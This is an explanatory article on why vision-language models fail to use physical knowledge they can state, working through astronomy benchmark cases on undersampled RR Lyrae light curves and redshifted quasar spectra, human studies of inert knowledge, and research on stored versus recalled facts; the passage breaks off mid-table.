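# Why multimodal AI models fail to use physical and expert knowledge they already have

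## What it means for a model to know something and not use it

Someone who knows that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains may still cook pasta at 3,000 metres for the time on the packet, find it undercooked, and blame the brand. They could explain the effect at once if a friend asked about air pressure and boiling points, but the undercooked pasta did not remind them of it.

Multimodal models, which take images (and sometimes audio or video) as well as text and answer in text, show a similar failure. A model may correctly explain a physical effect, meaning a regularity of nature or of measurement that changes how something appears in data, and then misread an image in which that effect is at work. Redshift, for example, stretches light from a distant galaxy to longer wavelengths before it reaches Earth, so every feature in the galaxy's spectrum moves toward the red. Aliasing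 occurs when an instrument samples a signal too rarely to follow its changes, so that a fast regular cycle looks slow or random. Both effects occur in astronomical data that models have misread. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* that researchers increasingly propose such models as general-purpose tools for interpreting scientific data, so it matters in practice why a model that can state the relevant fact fails to use it.

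### How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

Most of the evidence concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They usually have three parts. A neural network called an image encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that describe what the patches contain. A connector, often a fairly small network, converts those vectors into the form that the language backbone uses for words. The backbone, a text model like those that run chatbots, processes the converted image and the words of the question as one sequence. Designs differ, and some developers train the whole system on images and text together from the start, but every design has to turn the image into numbers that the backbone can process.

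Most of the factual knowledge is in the backbone. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the backbone learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, including physics textbooks and lecture notes, and so learns what they contain about redshift or aliasing. The encoder learns from images, often with captions. A model's ability to explain aliasing may therefore come from quite different material than its ability to pick out the dots on a graph. In the usual design, the encoder also processes the image without access to the question, and the backbone cannot recover any detail the encoder drops.

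After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. This later training adds comparatively few facts but strongly affects how the model responds, including how literally it takes a question and whether it mentions a problem that nobody asked about.

A model's stored knowledge is fixed at inference time, when the trained model answers an input. The prompt (everything the user and the operator supply) and the text the model has produced so far can vary. In the astronomy tests by Ren and colleagues, which have a typical layout, a system message sets out the task and any guidance on classification, and a user message adds a short instruction with the image or a table of measurements. Many current models then write out their reasoning before they answer. Each piece of text a model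 produces becomes input for the next, so a remark about sparse sampling early in the reasoning can change the answer.

Ren and colleagues required the answer first and the reason second, in two labelled fields, so the model may have composed the reason to account for an answer it had already given. Problems like this make it harder to establish whether a model *used* an effect than whether its answer was right.

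### Measuring the gap

In the narrowest useful sense, a model knows an effect if it passes a knowledge check, meaning that it can state or explain the effect when asked directly, without the image. For aliasing, the question might be why a regular signal can look irregular when an instrument records it only once every few days. A model that answers correctly may or may not understand aliasing in any richer sense.

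Unprompted use means that a model applies its knowledge of an effect to an input that shows the effect, when nothing in the prompt names or describes it. For example, a researcher might give the model a plot of a star's brightness with a few dozen scattered points and ask what type of star it is. If the prompt adds that the observations are sparse and that a regular star may therefore look erratic, a correct answer no longer counts as unprompted, because the prompt contains a hint.

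The gap is the share of cases in which the model passes the first test and fails the second. As a fraction:

gap = effects the model explains but does not use ÷ all effects the model explains

Suppose a researcher tests one model on 100 effects, with one knowledge check and one image for each. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example | Uses it unprompted | Does not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
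| Explains it when asked | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Cannot explain it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The model explains 80 effects but fails to apply 60 of them, so the gap is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The calculation leaves out the 15 effects in the lower row that the model neither explains nor uses, because it lacks that knowledge in the first place. The 5 effects it uses but can't explain may be lucky guesses, or the model may have learned that a certain look goes with a certain label without learning why.

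The gap is the share of effects a model can explain but fails to use, and measuring it requires testing the same effects both ways and matching the results effect by effect in a table. The two total scores are not enough. If a model scores 80% on the questions and 25% on the images across 100 effects, the scores differ by 55 points, but the model might have used as many as 25 of the 80 effects it could explain or as few as 5. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 94%.

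Each image also has to show its effect clearly enough that a specialist with the same image and prompt could infer it. Otherwise, a failure reflects a flaw in the test. The question has to depend on the effect, since a model that correctly counts the dots on a graph has no reason to mention aliasing. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model used what it knows. An astronomer who audited correct answers about galaxy spectra for Ren and colleagues found physically inconsistent reasoning in about a quarter of them.

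Few studies measure exactly this gap, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar one. It uses 654 images, each paired with a request that has a hidden flaw. For example, a user asks for "the computer" to be turned off and put away when there are several computers on the desk. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, raised the flaw on its own in 31.5% of cases. When asked a yes-or-no question about the flaw, such as whether several objects could fit the request, it answered correctly in 83.5%. These totals imply that o3 had failed to mention between 62% and 82% of the flaws it could confirm when asked.

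That is a large shortfall, but the direct question came with the image and specified the kind of flaw to look for, so it worked as a hint rather than a check of what the model knew. Every image in the set also had a flaw, so a model that tended to agree that something was wrong would have scored well without looking closely. The comparison shows that asking makes a great difference, but it shows less about what the model knew beforehand.

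### Inert knowledge in people

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1929) described a similar problem in education. In *The Aims of Education*, an essay that began as a 1916 address to mathematics teachers, he warned against "inert ideas", which the mind receives "without being utilised, or tested, or thrown into fresh combinations". His example was a child who can solve a quadratic equation but has no idea what it is for. He thought that keeping knowledge from becoming inert was the central problem of all education. Later education researchers adopted the term and distinguished inert knowledge from parroting, which is repeating a sentence without understanding it. A pupil with inert knowledge may fully understand an idea but never use it outside the examination.

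The best-known experiments on the subject are in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), which used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with a ray, but a ray strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, and a weaker ray does nothing to the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Of 50 students who tried the puzzle with no preparation, 4 found this solution.

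Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, but a small group can pass, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, took a break of a few minutes, and then tried the doctor's puzzle. Twelve of them had an extra sentence in their instructions saying that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 without that sentence, 3 found it (20%), and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the three had used the story.

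Faulty memory does not explain the difference. Both groups had written the story out from memory beforehand, which was in effect a knowledge check, and both reproduced roughly three quarters of its content.

A second experiment left out the irrelevant stories and gave everyone the hint at the end. Before the hint, 43% of the students found the solution, and the total rose to 76% after it. Students who read the story after working on the puzzle for ten minutes did no better than those who read it first, though one might expect them to notice its relevance more easily. Bauernschmidt's later thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the basic advantage of the hint.

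*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested what helps people notice, without a hint, that an earlier story applies to a new puzzle. Summarising a single story did little, and neither did a statement or diagram of its principle. When students described what two such stories had in common, they often arrived at the general idea, and those who grasped it better were more likely to solve the puzzle. Of the students who had seen only a pair of diagrams, one with a single large arrow and one with several small arrows converging on a point, roughly 10% solved the puzzle before a hint, about the same as students who had seen nothing. With the hint, the total rose to about 70%.

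Even the benefit of two stories was fragile. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had students read two stories, spend half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, and then attempt the puzzle straight away or a week later in a different room. Depending on the group, 6% to 11% solved it before the hint, no better than students do without a story. Including those who solved it after the hint, the total was 38% to 71%.

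Surface similarity helps much more. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) tested students who had read the doctor's puzzle and its solution in a psychology textbook some days earlier. They asked the students how to use a laser to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass. Without a hint, 81% thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not contain the puzzle. A laser is much more like the X-rays in the doctor's puzzle than an army is. In *Reviving inert knowledge* (2009), Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues describe the same tendency across the wider literature. People are mostly reminded of an earlier case by a similar setting or similar characters, and much less often by a similar underlying structure.

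The parallel with models is imperfect. These students had to carry an idea from warfare to medicine, while a model that overlooks aliasing in a plot fails to apply a general fact to a plain instance of it, which ought to be easier. The hint also narrowed the students' search. Gick and Holyoak point out that a student with three stories in mind could try each in turn, which would be hopeless with everything a person has ever learned. But the experiments do show that a person can retain a piece of knowledge, fail to use it, and then use it readily after a one-sentence hint. Most studies of models follow the same method of testing knowledge and use separately and then seeing what a hint changes, though a hint to a model needs its own controls.

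### Four explanations

For models there are four competing accounts of the gap:

1. The model has stored the knowledge, but the input does not trigger its retrieval.
2. The knowledge came from text, and what the image encoder passes on does not connect to it.
3. The model detects the effect, but answers the question as the user posed it and leaves the effect out.
4. The model can recite the fact, but never acquired the ability to use it.

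## Two cases from astronomy: undersampled stars and redshifted light

Any explanation of the gap has to account for two failures in the astronomy tests by Ren and colleagues. Models mistake fast-pulsing stars for galaxies with an active black hole, because the telescope measured the stars too rarely to show the pulses. They also misidentify the peaks in the spectrum of a distant quasar, because redshift has moved the peaks far from their usual wavelengths. Astronomy students learn about both effects early on.

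### Why a regular star can look random

RR Lyrae stars are old stars that swell and shrink in a regular cycle, usually in less than a day, brightening and fading as they do. They all have about the same true brightness, so the fainter one looks, the farther away it is, and astronomers use them to measure distances. Astronomers find them using light curves, which plot an object's brightness over time. But a telescope that surveys a large part of the sky may return to each patch only every few days, and by then an RR Lyrae star has gone through several cycles.

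If a star has a period of 0.55 days and a telescope measures it every 3 days, the star goes through 3 ÷ 0.55 = 5.45 cycles between measurements. The five whole cycles don't show up in the data, so the star appears to have advanced only 0.45 of a cycle each time.

| Day | Cycles since the start | Position within the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 10.91 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 16.36 | 0.36 |
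| 12 | 21.82 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 27.27 | 0.27 |

A much slower star that went through only 0.45 of a cycle in 3 days would produce the same measurements. Its period would be 3 ÷ 0.4545, or 6.6 days, so an astronomer with only these measurements could conclude that the star pulses twelve times more slowly than it does. Similarly, a wagon wheel on film can seem to roll slowly backwards because its spokes turn so far between frames. An instrument needs more than two measurements per cycle to follow it, a threshold known as the Nyquist limit. With one measurement every 3 days, any cycle shorter than 6 days will look slower than it is.

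Real surveys are less regular than this because of clouds, moonlight and competing targets. An observation made 2.6 hours late records the star a fifth of a cycle later than planned, and one made a day late records it almost two cycles later. The measurements therefore fall at unrelated points in the cycle, and the light curve shows scatter between the star's faintest and brightest levels.

By contrast, a Mira star, a red giant that pulses over many months, produces a smooth light curve when observed on the same schedule. If its period is 300 days, it moves through one hundredth of a cycle in 3 days, and a day's delay adds only a third of that.

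Astronomers can recover the fast cycle by folding the light curve. They choose a trial period, divide the time of each measurement by it, and keep the remainder, which is the position within the cycle. If the period is right, measurements from different months line up into one clean pulse. Irregular timing helps because a false period then fits badly. *Domain-Informed Multi-View Self-Supervision for Astronomical Light-Curve Representation Learning with JEPA* (2026) trains a network on light curves and includes folded versions because a star's period can be shorter than the time between observations.

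Nobody can fold a plot by eye, but an astronomer will expect scatter if they know that RR Lyrae stars pulse in under a day and see from the time axis that the points are days apart. They are most likely to confuse the star with an active galaxy, whose light varies irregularly as gas falls into the black hole at its centre. This light varies over months and years, so neighbouring points tend to be similar in brightness, whereas in an undersampled RR Lyrae star the brightness changes sharply from one point to the next.

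### The light-curve test

Ren and colleagues' benchmark, *AstroVLBench*, contains more than 4,100 test items covering five kinds of data: photographs of galaxies, radio maps, brightness measurements across many wavelengths, light curves, and spectra. The team removed coordinates and catalogue names so a model could not identify an object and recall its published class.

The light-curve test uses 142 simulated objects, with realistic observing schedules and noise. Each plot shows an object's brightness in six colour bands. The objects are 30 active galaxies, 30 RR Lyrae stars, 22 Miras, 30 Type Ia supernovae (exploding white dwarfs) and 30 tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart. The model has to choose one of these five classes for each object.

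The main comparison covered six leading models from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro classified 61.3% of the objects correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified 38.7%. Grok-4 and Intern-S1-Pro each scored 31.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B each scored 21.1% because they labeled every object an active galaxy.

Ren and colleagues then varied the prompt and the data format for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These follow-up results can be safely compared only within a single table, because GPT-5.2's and Claude's scores under the original conditions differ between the main table and the follow-up tables, though Gemini's do not. On light curves, GPT-5.2 scores 38.7% in one table and 35.9% in the other, and Claude scores 21.1% and 30.3%. On one question about spectra, Claude scores 82.0% in the main table and 39.6% in the follow-up. Separate runs might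 explain the differences, but that 42-point gap is larger than most of the effects they studied.

The prompt experiment used the same plots with three sets of instructions. The unguided prompt listed the five classes. The physical prompt explained what each object is and why its light varies, including the fact that RR Lyrae stars have a short period. The third prompt described what each class looks like on a plot. According to this prompt, an RR Lyrae star appears as "dense scatter (white noise) over long timelines" because sparse sampling aliases its cycle, which lasts less than a day.

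| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, unguided prompt | 52.8% | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Overall accuracy, physical prompt | 61.3% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Overall accuracy, appearance prompt | 65.5% | 43.7% | 42.3% |
| RR Lyrae detection rate, physical prompt | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| RR Lyrae detection rate, appearance prompt | 90% | 97% | 53% |

The detection rate is the share of the 30 RR Lyrae stars that the model labelled as such. With the physical prompt, Gemini found 10 of them, and GPT-5.2 and Claude found none. With the appearance prompt, the three models found 27, 29 and 16. GPT-5.2 and Claude got slightly fewer objects right with the physical prompt alone than with no guidance.

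Ren and colleagues argue that limited perception cannot fully explain the models' failures. Astronomers routinely work out how a survey's schedule distorts a signal, but in the researchers' view, Gemini did not infer from the physical description that it should consider this distortion. They call this an incomplete deployment of relevant knowledge at inference time.

### How well the result supports that reading

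The jump in detection rates is striking, but a model can find every RR Lyrae star by using the label freely. GPT-5.2 came close to doing so. With the appearance prompt it also gave the label to 64% of the Miras (14 of 22) and 40% of the active galaxies (12 of 30). The share of its RR Lyrae labels that were right was therefore at most

29 ÷ (29 + 14 + 12) = 29 ÷ 55 ≈ 53%,

and less if it also mislabelled any supernovae or tidal disruption events. Its false-alarm rate, the share of other objects that it called RR Lyrae, was at least 26 out of 112, or 23%.

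The 53% figure is still far better than chance, since RR Lyrae stars make up only 21% of the set. The mistakes about Miras are harder to reconcile with an understanding of aliasing. A Mira's brightness changes smoothly over a period of many months, so sparse sampling still captures its cycle. A model that understood why a fast cycle turns into scatter would have had no reason to apply the idea to a Mira, unless it badly misread the plot.

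After the change of prompt, Gemini correctly identified 17 more RR Lyrae stars but gave only 6 more correct answers overall, so it must have lost 11 in the other four classes. Some of those were Miras, for which its detection rate fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5.2 gained 29 RR Lyrae stars but lost 18 other objects. Claude gained 16 with no net loss in the other classes, so its improvement is the most convincing of the three, although it still missed nearly half of the RR Lyrae stars.

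It is also unclear which part of the prompt changed the results, because Ren and colleagues rewrote the description of every class. For example, the appearance prompt described a tidal disruption event as keeping a constant colour as it fades, and a Type Ia supernova as having a second bump in its red light a few weeks after the peak. Any of these changes could have moved objects from one label to another. The description of RR Lyrae stars also combined an appearance, "dense scatter", with a cause, aliasing. A model could have matched "dense scatter" to a plot full of scattered dots without using the part about aliasing. A cleaner test would have been to add one sentence about the survey's schedule to the physical prompt and change nothing else.

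Another part of the benchmark shows that Gemini can sometimes work out what something looks like from a physical description. Ren and colleagues ran the same three kinds of prompt on 557 photographs of galaxies, some of which had an active black hole at the centre. The physical prompt described an immensely bright source of almost no size, and Gemini had to work out how it would look. The appearance prompt described what to look for, namely a sharp point of light and artefacts such as diffraction spikes. Gemini scored 64.1% unguided, 69.7% with the appearance prompt and 74.5% with the physical one. Its results were also more balanced with the physical prompt, which led it to identify about three quarters of each class correctly. With the appearance prompt, it recognised 90% of the ordinary galaxies but only 52% of the active ones.

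So Gemini's trouble with RR Lyrae stars is probably not a general inability to reason from physics to appearance. But the galaxy case requires only the short inference that a tiny, brilliant object will look like a bright dot. Even so, the physical prompt hardly helped the other two models. GPT-5.2 rose from 67.3% unguided to 68.0%, and Claude fell from 50.6% to 46.3%.

### Recall or inference

It is tempting to describe the RR Lyrae failure as a failure to remember something. But the physical prompt contained the most specific fact, the star's short period. To get from there to the right label, a model still had to do four things:

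1. Read from the time axis that the measurements are days apart.
2. Recall that a fast cycle looks random when an instrument samples it so sparsely.
3. Conclude that an RR Lyrae star would appear as scatter in this plot.
4. See that the plot does show scatter, and not the slower wandering of an active galaxy.

The appearance prompt supplied the sparse sampling, the principle of aliasing and the conclusion, leaving Gemini only the comparison with the plot. Gemini could evidently make that comparison in most cases, so much of its earlier failure must have occurred before that step. But because the prompt supplied all this information at once, the scores would be the same whether Gemini had overlooked the spacing of the points, failed to recall aliasing, or had both pieces of information but never combined them. Only the last is a failure of inference in the strict sense. Ren and colleagues'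 phrase, "incomplete deployment", covers all three.

Ren and colleagues did not ask the three models what aliasing is, or what an RR Lyrae star looks like when a survey observes it every few days, though such a knowledge check would have helped. They instead cite text-only tests of astronomical knowledge, on which they say models such as Qwen3 and Claude Opus routinely score around 85%.

The source they cite for this is older than the models in question. *AstroMLab 1* (Ting, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 4,425 multiple-choice questions that an earlier version of Gemini had written from 885 astronomy review articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 85.0%. But later results support the general point. *AstroMLab 4* (2025) reports scores on the same benchmark of 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 67% for professional astronomers.

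Models with such scores can probably explain aliasing, which is standard material in signal processing textbooks, but a high average over thousands of questions does not establish that a model knows any particular effect. The questions cover topics such as why bright quasars become rarer at great distances, and a model could answer nine in ten of them while understanding only vaguely how survey schedules distort a light curve. Nobody can calculate the gap for these 30 stars without testing the models on aliasing itself.

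Exam results for slightly earlier models make the failure more puzzling. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at International Astronomy & Astrophysics Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models did on the theory and data-analysis exams from four years of a competition for school students. The data-analysis problems use real material, including light curves and spectra, and rely heavily on reading plots. GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, averaged 84.2% in theory and 88.5% in data analysis. The other four scored lower in data analysis than in theory. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 85.6% in theory and 75.7% in data analysis, and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 64.7% and 54.8%.

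The averages are rough because there were only eight data-analysis problems. But GPT-5 could clearly handle astronomical plots in some settings, and its successor seems unlikely to have lost this ability. One difference is that an exam problem usually specifies what to work out, whereas in the light-curve test the model had to identify, without being told, that the timing of the observations mattered.

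### Plots against tables of numbers

If a model has trouble reading the spacing of the dots, it should do better when given the measurements as numbers. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing each plot with a table of its times and brightness values. In another version, they shuffled the table's rows into random order.

| Light-curve accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
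| Plot | 61.3% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Table in order of time | 74.6% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Shuffled table | 68.3% | 41.6% | 40.1% |

All three models improved with the ordered table, Claude by more than 22 percentage points. The plot scores are identical to those with the physical prompt, so the models apparently received the same physical guidance here. If so, changing the format raised every model's overall accuracy more than describing the appearance of each class did. Gemini reached 74.6% with the numbers alone and no mention of aliasing, compared with 65.5% with a plot and the appearance prompt.

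This is good evidence that models lose useful information when they have to read a plot. A table gives the date of every measurement, while in a plot the model has to estimate it from the position of one dot among many, in six colours. The shuffled version suggests that exact values help even without their order, since the models still kept between two fifths and about half of their gain. Gemini's written reasons show that it tried to put the measurements back in order but managed this only over short stretches of time.

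The figures combine all five classes, so we can't tell from them whether the models recognised more RR Lyrae stars. Better dates could have helped just as much with supernovae, where the speed at which the brightness rises and falls is a useful clue. The samples are also small. Gemini classified ten more objects correctly with the shuffled table than with the plot, and its shuffled score falls within the 95% confidence interval for its plot score (53.5% to 69.0%).

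Tables are not always better than plots. In a test with 168 objects, the models classified galaxies from their brightness at wavelengths from visible light to the mid-infrared. Gemini scored 57.7% with plots and 51.8% with tables, and Claude scored 35.1% and 25.6%. GPT-5.2 did better with tables, scoring 57.7% compared with 38.1% with plots. Ren and colleagues suggest that a plot makes the overall shape of such a curve easy to see, whereas light curves depend on exact timing. That explanation fits Gemini's and Claude's results but not GPT-5.2's.

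The quality of the observations cannot explain Gemini's score of 33% with the physical prompt, because the light curves contain enough information for a nearly perfect score. Ren and colleagues note that Avocado, a specialised program for classifying light curves, correctly identifies 94% to 100% of active galaxies, Miras, RR Lyrae stars and tidal disruption events. However, its developers trained it on labelled light curves, so it did not have to derive the effects of sparse sampling from general knowledge.

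### Redshifted light

The other case concerns spectra, which show how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. Hot gas shines most strongly at particular wavelengths, which depend on the elements in it, and these appear in a spectrum as peaks called emission lines. The expansion of the universe, which causes redshift, stretches every wavelength by the same factor. Astronomers write it as 1 + z, where z is the redshift:

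observed wavelength = original wavelength × (1 + z)

One spectrum in the benchmark comes from a quasar, a very bright active galaxy, at a redshift of about 2.25, so every line in it arrives at about 3.25 times its original wavelength. Wavelengths here are in ångströms (Å), or tenths of a nanometre.

| Emission line | Original wavelength | Observed at z = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lyman-alpha (hydrogen) | 1,216 Å | 3,952 Å |
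| C IV (carbon) | 1,549 Å | 5,034 Å |
| C III] (carbon) | 1,909 Å | 6,204 Å |
| H-beta (hydrogen) | 4,861 Å | 15,798 Å |
| H-alpha (hydrogen) | 6,563 Å | 21,330 Å |

The spectra come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, which records light from about 3,600 to 9,800 Å. H-alpha and H-beta, which are prominent in the visible light of many nearby galaxies, have shifted well into the infrared, beyond the instrument's range. The instrument instead records lines that the quasar emitted as ultraviolet light.

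The models had to decide whether the quasar's spectrum contained both H-alpha and H-beta. It did not, and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly with the right explanation. It identified the peaks near 3,950 and 5,000 Å as Lyman-alpha and C IV, two ultraviolet lines that the prompt had not mentioned. It then worked out a redshift of about 2.25 and inferred that H-alpha and H-beta must lie outside the visible range.

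The prompt had mentioned redshift, however. It gave the original wavelengths of H-alpha and H-beta, with a warning that they "may be redshifted out of the optical wavelength range". The unprompted part of Gemini's inference was recalling the ultraviolet lines and matching them to the peaks.

The other models had the same warning but made less use of it. GPT-5.2 and Intern-S1-Pro mistook the peak near 5,000 Å for H-beta, as if the quasar were a nearby galaxy, and answered no because they could not find H-alpha. Their answer was correct but their reasoning was wrong, which the astronomer's audit also found in other spectra. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 picked out several peaks but mistook C III] for H-alpha and concluded that both lines were present.

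Simple arithmetic would have ruled out that last reading. Redshift multiplies all wavelengths by the same factor, so the ratio between two lines never changes. H-alpha's wavelength is always 1.35 times that of H-beta. The peaks at 6,204 and 5,034 Å have a ratio of 1.23, so they cannot be that pair. The peaks at 5,034 and 3,952 Å have a ratio of 1.27, which matches C IV and Lyman-alpha. Placing H-alpha at 6,204 Å would also make its wavelength shorter than the original, so the quasar would have to be moving towards Earth at more than 5% of the speed of light.

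Ren and colleagues attribute these errors to a failure of retrieval, in which the models did not recall Lyman-alpha and C IV and so forced the peaks onto the two lines named in the question. That is plausible, and failed recall seems a more likely cause here than in the case of the RR Lyrae stars, because the prompt left out the facts that the models needed. But the wording of the question may also have contributed, since a model that treats H-alpha and H-beta as the only candidates will assign them to whatever peaks are present. The models also located peaks imprecisely, and a model that misplaces a peak by a few hundred ångströms cannot use the ratios even if it recalls them correctly.

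The contrast between Gemini and the others also rests on one spectrum. Across all 700 spectra, Gemini answered the question correctly 73.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 71.4% a model would have scored by always answering yes, since 500 of the spectra contain both lines. In the main table Claude was the best of the six models, with 82.0%, and it wrongly reported the two lines in only 4% of the spectra that lacked them. The quasar was one of Claude's rare mistakes of this kind, at least in that run.

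In the follow-up runs, the models' ranking was reversed. Gemini again scored 73.9%, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% and Claude 39.6%. Ren and colleagues also added three labelled spectra to the prompt in these runs, one with both lines and two without, which raised Gemini's score to 78.9%, GPT-5.2's to 72.6% and Claude's to 55.4%. The two weaker models each gained about 16 points, but neither did clearly better than a model that always answered yes.

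## First explanation: the knowledge is stored but not retrieved

Ren and colleagues attribute the misread quasar spectrum to a failure of retrieval. Researchers who study factual errors in language models hold a general version of this view. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store far more facts than the model retrieves when given only a question. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model learned the fact but could not retrieve it from the input. Almost all the evidence for this comes from text, and much of it from trivia questions.

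### Encoded facts and recalled facts

A model can answer a quiz question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it failed to retrieve it, so a quiz score can't distinguish the two. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) told them apart by testing each fact in several ways. They call missing facts "empty shelves" and retrieval failures "lost keys."

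The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether a model had encoded them, meaning that training had stored them in its weights. One fact is that three former members of another group formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it finish the sentence. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. A model passed if it was right in more than half of its attempts at either version. It had to answer without thinking, the researchers' word for writing out reasoning before the answer, because thinking might let it work out a fact it had never stored.

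The recall test omitted the article. Two questions asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions gave his name and asked for the band. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly in most attempts. Each model answered these questions both with and without thinking.

Two of the 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, also took the light-curve test. The table gives the share of facts in each group.

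| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, recalled without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 0.9% |
| Encoded, recalled only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 13.0% |
| Not encoded, but answered with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Not encoded, not answered | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 85.2% |

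Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 12.5% of the facts, but it had encoded 87% of the facts it missed (10.9 ÷ 12.5). That share was 75% for GPT-5 and 72% for GPT-5.2, but only 13% for Gemma 3 1B, a small model that had stored little. In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 times as many parameters, encoding failures fell to 23% of all facts while recall failures rose to 32%.

Obscure facts were only slightly less likely than popular ones to be stored in the weights, but they were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Recall also fell when questions reversed the order of the article, from 82.9% of encoded facts to 74% for GPT-5. Yet with four possible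 answers to choose from, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed questions. Given a bassist's name, for example, the models could recognise the band among the options but often failed to name it without them.

These percentages depend on a looser standard for encoding a fact than for knowing it. A model counts as having encoded a fact with one success out of two, but as not knowing it with one failure out of four. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the failures without thinking came from the reverse questions alone, so the model could often state the supposedly lost fact in one direction. The opening of the article, typically about 100 words, may also have helped a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from it. The results are good evidence that strong models store many facts they cannot reliably produce, but the exact percentages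 are less certain.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. It's odd that thinking helps at all, since answering a question like who played bass in a band doesn't require any reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. With thinking, these models gave the right answer more consistently, which would not happen if thinking only made their guesses more varied and so more likely to include the right one. The researchers cannot rule out that a model pieced the answer together from other facts, but they think this less likely for such simple questions. The Gemma models, which had no special training in thinking, became less consistent when prompted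 to reason step by step.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking improves recall. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on one set of difficult questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A model performs more computation for every extra piece of text, and this alone evidently accounts for some of the benefit of reasoning. The filler helped less when it became very long, and it never helped as much as real reasoning.

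The rest comes from what the model writes. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that gave away the answer from the list and added the remaining facts to the question. The model now answered correctly with thinking off, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the needed fact easier to recall.

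Priming can also mislead a model when the facts it recalls are false. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

A model looking at a light curve might prime itself in the same way by writing that the measurements were three days apart and that the star pulsed every half day, since facts like these often appear together in explanations of aliasing. The test required the label first, so this could help only if the model reasoned before answering. Even then, it may not recall the relevant knowledge. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default,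 reason in the way that best brings out their knowledge.

### Supplying the start of the answer

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often recall it when given its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cue on 16 open models. They began each model's reply with the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer and let the model continue. They focused on answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the cue would be the whole answer. On three sets of English trivia questions, the cue corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of the models, and 22% to 33% in the three least accurate.

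A correct first token might help a model recall an answer or just make the answer easier to guess. To tell these apart, Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason 16 times, without a cue, through each question they had answered wrong. If any of the 16 attempts was correct, they counted the error as recoverable by thinking.

| Errors corrected by the first token | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
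|---|---|---|
| Errors that thinking could recover | 59.9% | 61.0% |
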